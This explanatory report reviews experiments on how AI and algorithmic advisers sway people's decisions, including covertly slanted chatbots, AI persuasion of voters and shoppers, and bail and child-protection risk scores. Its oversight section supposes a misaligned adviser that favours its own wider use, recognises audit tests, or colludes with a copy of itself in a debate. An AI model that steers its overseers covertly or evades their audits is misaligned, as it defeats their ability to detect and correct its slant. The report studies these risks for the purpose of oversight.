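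The 90% figure counts anyone who gave two of the three interview places to the tool's favourites and the third to another candidate. Each favoured candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75% to about 95%, while each of the others' fell to about 55%. That is a large gap between equally qualified people, although the candidates the tool didn't favour were still often chosen.

Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". This may overestimate how much people resist obvious bias, because participants mostly followed the tool even when it recommended only one race, which is a very obvious bias.

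Distrusting the tool gave limited protection. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool was severely biased against those candidates. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched familiar stereotypes, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but by 49 points when it ran the other way. These are exploratory results from small groups, and people gave their ratings after making their choices. The results suggest that people watch for the kinds of bias they have heard about, which would be little help against an adviser whose aims nobody had guessed.

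Because the four candidates were equally good, following the tool never produced a visibly bad choice. The same was true in Anthropic's trial, where analysts sided with the agent on most decisions between two defensible methods. A slant is hardest to notice in close calls like these, which are common in official decisions.

### Promoting a product without saying so

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a slanted adviser that could talk, unlike the tool in the hiring experiment, which only marked its preferred candidates. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book, which they believed they would receive. A random fifth of the books were secretly designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

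| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

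Compared with the neutral chat, open promotion changed the choices of about 34 shoppers in 100, and hidden promotion changed about 14. Hiding the slant therefore reduced the adviser's influence by more than half. The five models did not differ significantly, so the ability to sway shoppers doesn't seem limited to one company's system.

The models rarely made outright false claims. The tactics that best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. The result fits the earlier theory, in which an adviser can steer a listener through emphasis and omission.

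Choosing an e-book is also a low-stakes decision among similar options. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and only about a third kept the book. That share was about the same whether or not a model had promoted the sponsored books, so the steering doesn't seem to have left people with books they valued less. In the groups where the model had promoted those books, learning about the sponsorship afterwards lowered the share by about 5 percentage points.

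### AI against expert persuaders

Job candidates and books leave people with few prior commitments to defend. To test AI on political opinions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something non-political:

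| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

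The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. An office could set a similar limit by asking for short memos, though an adviser as persuasive as a champion debater would still have considerable influence.

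Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people, and the news site DIGIT reported that rewarding models for persuasiveness made them less accurate. More generally, training on human approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

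When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Those participants had agreed to discuss a set topic with someone who argued one side of it. In ordinary use, a slanted assistant would have to wait for a relevant topic to come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to slip in a sentence or two against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs or money.

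Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

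Part of the explanation is that users rarely saw the hidden argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. But even among users who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained discussion, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded than the others.

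Timing also explains part of the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some users had seen the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that much of the 21 points would also have faded, but Velez and colleagues cancelled the later survey that would have tested this.

These results are evidence against one form of slow steering, in which an assistant gradually changes its users' politics while helping them plan trips. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. The hidden instructions also made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

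An adviser on official decisions is in a much stronger position because the official raises the subject. With every report, a child-protection worker asks the adviser whether to investigate, which gives it a chance to influence the decision. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden argument about basic income. Salvi's hidden promotion also worked on people who had asked for a recommendation.

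Such an adviser doesn't need to change anyone's opinions for long, either. If an official signs a decision five minutes after reading a recommendation, it doesn't matter whether the argument would still persuade them months later. The adviser could steer the official slowly by pushing many separate decisions slightly in the same direction, and the official's general views might never change.

### Warnings and opposing advisers

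People who can't spot a slant themselves could be warned about it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this on 3,208 Americans who discussed political questions with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the shift in opinion by about 48%, without significantly reducing trust in generative AI overall.

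In the second of Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue, but this made no significant further difference. That is surprising if they were reasoning like the budget official in Crawford and Sobel's model, who must know a bias's direction to correct for it. The participants may instead have given the AI's arguments less weight. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether a warning would also make people resist accurate advice.

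Salvi's shoppers got much less protection. The warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups with and without labels also took part a few weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels but didn't connect them with how the model described the books. Another possible reason is that most people in the political experiments already held the opposite view and could return to it, whereas the shoppers were asking because they hadn't decided. Officials who consult an adviser about an unfamiliar case are more like the shoppers.

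Disclosure also requires someone to know about or suspect the slant. A company can label a sponsored book, but the developers of a misaligned adviser might not know what slant to disclose. A general notice on every screen would avoid that problem, though staff who saw it fifty times a day would probably stop reading it.

Adding a second adviser who argues the other side could help even when nobody knows which one is slanted. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared two ways of advising people who were judging claims about COVID-19. Some heard from a single AI consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Others followed a debate between two AI systems, one on each side. The debate group judged the claims more accurately and were less likely to abandon a correct belief.

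*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this benefit may not extend to AI judges. When the model Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate mostly entrenched whatever belief it started with:

| Judge's starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
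| Mistaken | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate prevented the harm that a lone consultant did to correct judges, but it didn't correct the mistaken ones. An organisation that used a cheaper model as the judge to save staff time might therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

Debate also works best when one side is arguing for a truth that can be checked. The hiring experiment had no right answer, so an opposing adviser could only have pointed out that the other candidates were just as good. That might have been enough to stop participants from habitually choosing the candidates the tool favoured, but it would also have given them more to read in their four minutes. Debate also requires advisers that really oppose each other. Two copies of the same misaligned model might produce a convincing debate in which the side they were both biased against always lost.

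### From participants to overseers

These experiments show that ordinary commercial models can steer people skilfully when given an aim. The researchers supplied the slant in every case, so the results don't show that any AI system has hidden aims. It is less clear how well the models could steer the people who oversee them.

Overseers may be safer than the participants, who mostly worked alone, had no records of earlier advice, spent minutes on each choice and had no duty to check anything. An official can ask a colleague, look up a file and take an extra day over a strange recommendation. Officials may also have to defend a decision on appeal, while Salvi's shoppers did not have to justify their choice of novel.

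Records are probably the most valuable of these advantages, because they can reveal a slant that is invisible in any single case. Suppose a hiring tool favours white candidates for 74% of vacancies when the candidates are equally good, as the moderately biased tool did. An auditor who compared its choices with an even split would have about an 80% chance of detecting the bias after about 30 vacancies, using the usual threshold for statistical significance. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes.

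The opposing argument is that workload and trust remove these advantages. Wilson and colleagues chose four minutes per vacancy to match the time pressure of real résumé screening, so their participants weren't unusually rushed. A colleague who consults the same adviser is little help. Trust also tends to grow with use, and ratings of trust in Velez's chatbot rose slightly during the four weeks before the hidden instructions began. Users who trusted it more seemed easier to persuade, though that difference could be due to chance. Unlike a consumer, who can switch chatbots, a caseworker usually has to use what the agency bought.

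Audits have limits too. The auditor in the hiring example has to think of counting by race. If a misaligned adviser favoured applicants likely to support its own wider use, auditors might not think to check for that. Repeated test questions would catch an adviser that always slants its answers, but could miss one that recognised the tests or slanted its answers only in a few important cases.

None of these experiments gave working officials a slanted adviser for months, with their normal colleagues, files and caseload, so the size of the advantage is a matter of judgment. The advantage is probably real for decisions that an office makes often and can count, if someone outside the daily work counts them. For a rare decision, such as whether to approve a new AI system, there may be no similar cases to compare. The overseers would then have to rely on their own reading of the advice, the task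 on which participants in these experiments did worst.

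## Judges and risk scores

Judges who set bail are among the few officials whose use of advisory software researchers have tested on real cases. They decide many similar cases, and the law defines their goal fairly precisely. American courts have also adopted risk scores at different times and under different rules, which lets economists compare decisions made with and without them.

### From nine factors to a recommendation

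The Public Safety Assessment rates a defendant using nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. Staff look up the facts in court databases, so they don't need to interview the defendant. They assign points for each fact and convert the points into a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The developers derived the points from a dataset of 750,000 observations (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

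The scores don't include any advice. The local table that turns them into a recommendation is called the Decision Making Framework. A 2020 draft by Imai and colleagues gives these rules for Dane County, Wisconsin:

- If both scores are 4 or lower and there is no violence flag, the recommendation is a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.
- If either score is 6 or there is a violence flag, the recommendation is a large cash bail.
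- In all other cases, the recommendation is a small cash bail.

A defendant who scores 5 for the risk of a new arrest may therefore have to pay bail when a defendant who scores 4 does not. Another county could draw the line elsewhere without changing anybody's score. The choice depends on how much risk a county will accept to keep people out of jail, which data on past defendants can't determine.

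### The randomised trial in Dane County

The officials in the Dane County trial were court commissioners, who handle a defendant's first hearing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that a commissioner typically saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. The commissioner had a sworn police statement and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one.

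In the half of cases with a printout of the scores and recommendation, both lawyers could see it too (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The printout may therefore have influenced the commissioner partly through the prosecutor, as may have happened in the Mims case.

The counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues show which decisions produced the 5.6-point rise in agreement with the recommendation:

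| | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Software recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout changed which defendants had to pay bail but hardly changed how many did, because harsher decisions for some cancelled out milder ones for others. This explains why Imai and colleagues, who compared how often judges set each kind of bail, found little overall impact on decisions.

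These 1,891 cases come from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months. The final report by Danser and colleagues covers the whole period and again finds modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it was not.

Very few people made these decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding cases with and without the printout. The county's reports refer to more than one commissioner, but there was only one session each weekday, with one commissioner presiding. The results may therefore reflect the habits of a handful of people. Those people may also have learned from the printouts what the software treated as risky and used that knowledge in cases without a printout, which would make the measured effect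 too small.

The recommendations had much more control over how closely defendants were supervised, a decision the bail figures leave out. Commissioners could refer defendants to the county's pretrial services office for supervision and specify the level, but they rarely if ever specified it. Greiner and colleagues report that for defendants with a printout, the office simply used the recommended level. So the recommendation, which the same report calls non-binding, in effect set the level of supervision.

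The county extended the software to all eligible defendants in custody before the results were in. In a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the assessment for each of them from 3 January 2020, and the final report came out four years later.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is harder to tell whether the printout improved decisions. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases have a known outcome.

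Detained defendants may be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score, because a judge may have detained someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. It may therefore be wrong to fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score.

The problem is milder in Dane County, because people can pay cash bail and go free. But researchers still can't see how those people would have behaved with only a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to solve this. The groups with and without the printout are alike, so each should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Anyone in that share who didn't get one had to pay needlessly. If the share correctly given a signature bond is one percentage point higher with the printout,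 the share made to pay needlessly must be one point lower, even though nobody knows how many people paid needlessly in either group.

In Imai and colleagues' data, 52.4% of defendants without a printout got a signature bond and were not arrested again, compared with 53.1% of those with one. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and were arrested again fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences could easily be chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. (Their method assumes that the printout affected defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, which the supervision rule makes doubtful.)

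The final report also found no significant effect on arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Its two likely explanations are that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, and that bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second is right, even perfect advice about bail could hardly have reduced crime.

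Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the software had decided alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range for each result. Even so, they found that the software would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. This may be due more to the county's table than to the scores, because the table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the commissioners imposed it in about 25%.

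### Judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) separates a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. It studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long used a risk score and often overrode it. It compares a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If fewer of the judge's released defendants miss court or get arrested, the judge's overrides have improved on the algorithm's choices.

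This requires knowing how the people the judge detained but the algorithm would release would have behaved if freed. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges faced similar defendants. Suppose that a judge frees 70% of defendants below some score, and 14% of those freed get into trouble. For a judge who frees 80%, the figure is 16%, and for one who frees 90%, it is 18%. Extending the line suggests that 20% would get into trouble if everyone below that score went free. Angelova and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation at many scores.

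In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The better judges were usually fairer too, with smaller gaps in release between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

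The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have differed in how they used information it lacked. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain people with low scores, while the better judges largely ignored the event. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the weaker judges also jailed people with out-of-state addresses more often, although such an address predicted little.

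These judges overrode the algorithm often, so they were not rubber-stamping its recommendations. But most of them lacked the kind of control that Pettit's cowboy has, because they overrode correct recommendations about as often as they would have by chance. An agency that took their high override rate as proof of good oversight would be badly mistaken.

The sample included only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the better 10% were about six people. The results also depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges' only legitimate aims are preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Angelova and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that the law forbids other aims, and they get similar results with different definitions of misconduct.

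All the judges had the risk score, so the study can't measure how much the score changed their decisions overall. But release rates fell sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just on either side of that point had nearly the same predicted risk, which suggests that the recommendation itself influenced the judges.

### A recommendation added to an existing score

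Albright tested that possibility directly in Kentucky. The state's own checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and court staff told the judge by telephone whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a state law left the scoring unchanged but added a recommendation of lenient bail, meaning no payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of the cases Albright studied qualified for lenient bail under the new rule, but judges had previously granted it in 32%.

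After this law, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the law, so it should have changed little if recommendations only informed them about risk. The analysis covers about 131,000 cases and leaves out offences for which the same law directed police to stop making arrests.

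Some of that rise may have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between risk scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the possibility that the law led judges to use them in the rest, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points of the gap to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, this is an increase of 30–40%.

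People charged with minor offences who had no risk factors provide another check. A judge can easily see without software that they are low-risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is liability, the blame a judge expects if a decision turns out badly. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released without payment, and would take 10 units of blame for it. The expected blame for leniency is 2 units. If demanding money has an expected downside of 1.5 units, the judge demands money. But if the state recommends leniency, a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. If the judge's share falls to 6 units, the expected blame for leniency falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without payment, even though the judge still estimates the risk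 at 20%.

A harsh recommendation would have the opposite effect, because a judge who released someone against it would be more exposed to blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

If this is right, a system can gain authority over people who don't trust it. A judge who follows the software to avoid blame doesn't have to believe that it predicts better than they do, so this isn't automation bias, and teaching judges about the software's errors might not make them follow it less. The authority goes to whoever sets the cut-off. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 points would have matched the judges' existing leniency, so by choosing 14 the state was asking for far more lenient bail decisions than judges had been making.

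The evidence that judges followed recommendations to avoid blame is weaker than the evidence that recommendations affected their decisions. Albright had no measure of the blame that judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they learned from it what level of risk other people considered acceptable. Either reason would also produce more lenient bail without new information about defendants.

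Albright cites two other studies that also suggest recommendations influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetical mistakes in sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler kind of advice, and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations affected judges' sentences. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in American immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

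More lenient bail doesn't necessarily mean more people go home, since some would have paid anyway. Megan Stevenson first studied the Kentucky law in 2018, looking at the effect of the whole package of changes. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), research on the Kentucky tool found no overall increase in releases and a wider racial gap, because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

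### Advice that faded or went unread

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk-scoring tool to identify low-risk offenders who could be kept out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found the tool's recommendations affected sentences less over time. Oberman's model, in which reliance builds with use, would predict the opposite unless reliance also faded quickly.

Virginia's judges also departed from the advice in consistent ways. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. According to Pruss, strict adherence would have lengthened young people's sentences, so the judges' discretion protected young people but harmed Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. But they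 assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so their estimate is fully exposed to the selective labels problem.

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool seems to have had almost no influence. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public objections, the state had stopped showing judges the risk scores. The tool only suggested that judges order "additional information" on low- and high-risk defendants, usually a background report. In many counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and one could take 60 days to prepare while the defendant waited in jail.

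Some judges didn't know where to find the recommendations or that their courts were supposed to use them. Others objected on principle, including one who said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But Pruss concludes that distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason, since most of the judges wanted more data and even those enthusiastic about risk scores dismissed this one. The state sentencing commission's early data also showed no impact, which is useful confirmation because interviews can be a poor guide to behaviour, as with the pilots who misjudged their own response to fire warnings.

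### How much influence the scores have

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign of over-reliance. They cite the Dane County trial, the high override rates and the fading effect in Virginia. They also cite an earlier review of 22 studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment but rated more than half of the studies as seriously open to bias. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively, and their review leaves out Albright's study.

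The effects in Kentucky and Dane County are similar in size when measured the same way, although the studies appear to conflict. In Dane County, the net switch rate was about 19%. In Kentucky, 69% of the relevant decisions would otherwise have been harsher, and lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, so the rate was about 22%. Some of that may be due to the risk levels. Kentucky's total effect was larger mainly because judges there would have had to change a far larger share of their decisions to follow the recommendations.

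Both results are modest because judges kept to their own view in roughly four out of five disagreements. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants gave way to a severely biased tool in about four out of five cases for well-paid jobs. Judges hear from two opposing lawyers and have information of their own, which probably makes them less likely to defer. But recommendations that shift a fifth of disputed decisions can still matter a great deal if they cover most of a state's defendants.

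The claim that judges don't over-rely on scores is less secure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges in Dane County who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, judges' decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen them and about 75% when they had. An unchanged error rate doesn't rule out over-reliance either, because seeing the recommendations could have helped judges avoid some mistakes and led them to make as many others.

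Even a small effect can amount to automation bias if the advice is poor. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores gave commissioners little information about risk in Dane County. If so, commissioners were relying on scores that didn't deserve much weight when they moved 13 in every 100 defendants with a score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail. They could hardly have known this, because the county had not yet tested the scores on its own defendants.

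## Child-protection workers and risk scores

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse and neglect a year. They can't visit every family, so staff read each report, check official records on the household and decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless, intrusive inquiry. Many of these workers, like many judges, now see a risk score with the file.

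In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania became the first to use such software. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how its Allegheny Family Screening Tool works. The tool uses linked county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home if they investigate, and shows staff a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. At the highest scores it recommends an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override this. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department, the county dropped that prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

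### A randomised trial in Colorado

Other agencies use similar scores without a default. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together*, 2026) ran a trial in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports and must decide unanimously. After hearing a report read aloud, the team could look up the score if the household had been randomly chosen to have it shown; otherwise, the same screen showed no score. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

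Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it. Access to the score did not change the overall investigation rate, which was about 30%. Yet children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations.

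These results are encouraging but not very secure. The change in the index is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injury admissions among 3,431 children, so the size of the effect depends on which children the analysis includes. The researchers also had ties to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, the centre supplied the scores and the list of which households got them, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan helps lead. But the hospital records came from the state's hospital association, and Grimon and Mills had registered in advance which types of hospital visit they would count, which made it harder for those ties to affect the result.

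### Influence through redirected attention

The earlier version of the paper reports that the share of children investigated at each score hardly changed when teams had the score, so a shift from low-scoring to high-scoring children does not seem to explain the result. Teams mainly changed which children they chose among those with similar scores.

The clearest example is the children who scored 20 but whom the teams decided not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score. The figure was 0.44 standard deviations lower when teams could see it, although they turned away about the same share of children who scored 20. This difference in harm could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children referred by teams that could see the score, compared with 6% for teams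 that couldn't. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably didn't prompt them to look harder.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams concentrate on information it left out. The score summarised the family's history but did not reflect the new report. A team that saw a high score might spend less time piecing together old records and more time asking what had changed since the last report, or who now had custody. The teams' notes give some support to this explanation. When the score was available, the notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody.

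This is weaker evidence than the hospital records. Grimon and Mills chose these groups of words after more open-ended searches of the notes had found no pattern. They also can't rule out that seeing a score, whatever the number, reminded teams to think about the family's history.

Agreement rates can fail to show this kind of influence at all. Suppose that, without the score, a team would investigate three of ten families who score 20, and with the score it investigates three others instead. The score has changed six decisions, but if we treat a 20 as advice to investigate, the agreement rate is 30% either way and the net switch rate is zero.

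The score in this example has influence but little real authority. Someone who knew only the score couldn't predict which three families the team would choose, because the team still weighs each report itself. An adviser that chose which facts to emphasise in each case would have more control. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, it could lead the team to a particular conclusion while leaving them the final judgment, and counting overrides wouldn't reveal this.

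### Teams that explained the score away

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how workers talk about a score, using transcripts of recorded team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The transcripts covered 207 reports, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each. A random subset of teams had access to the score. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool.

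Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When the score matched their own view, they noted this and moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained why the software must be wrong, arguing that it gave too much weight to old events or that it couldn't take a recent divorce into account. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision.

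Some of these objections were sound, because the software did ignore the new report. But the workers questioned only the scores they disagreed with. Several also misunderstood the tool and expected parents' criminal records, which it didn't use, to raise the score.

Timing may explain why these teams seem to have benefited less from the score than those in Grimon and Mills' trial. The Douglas County teams had instructions to form an initial view before looking at the score, which may have been too late for the score to change what they discussed. In the trial, teams looked at the score before they deliberated. Judging first may protect people from deferring to bad advice, but it may also keep them from using good advice to decide what to focus on. The counties differed in other ways too, and the Douglas County workers knew that researchers were recording them.

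### Scores that changed decisions directly

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, showing supervisors a risk score shifted their decisions toward it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for other children. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

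The supervisors evidently gave the score some authority over the highest-risk cases. Later reports are harder to interpret than hospital admissions. Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but they may also occur because children in foster care live away from the parents whom neighbours or teachers might otherwise have reported.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States where teams could see risk scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. Their data contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each pairing a child with a report. They conclude that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and didn't change decisions on high-risk ones. This effect faded over time.

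This evidence is weaker than the large dataset suggests, because the main estimates use only 6,845 observations. Morning and afternoon meetings also differed in ways that the score may not explain. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Data from before the tool could have shown whether this gap already existed, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon meetings throughout that period. Vaithianathan also develops such tools, though the paper's lukewarm conclusions don't suggest an effort to promote them.

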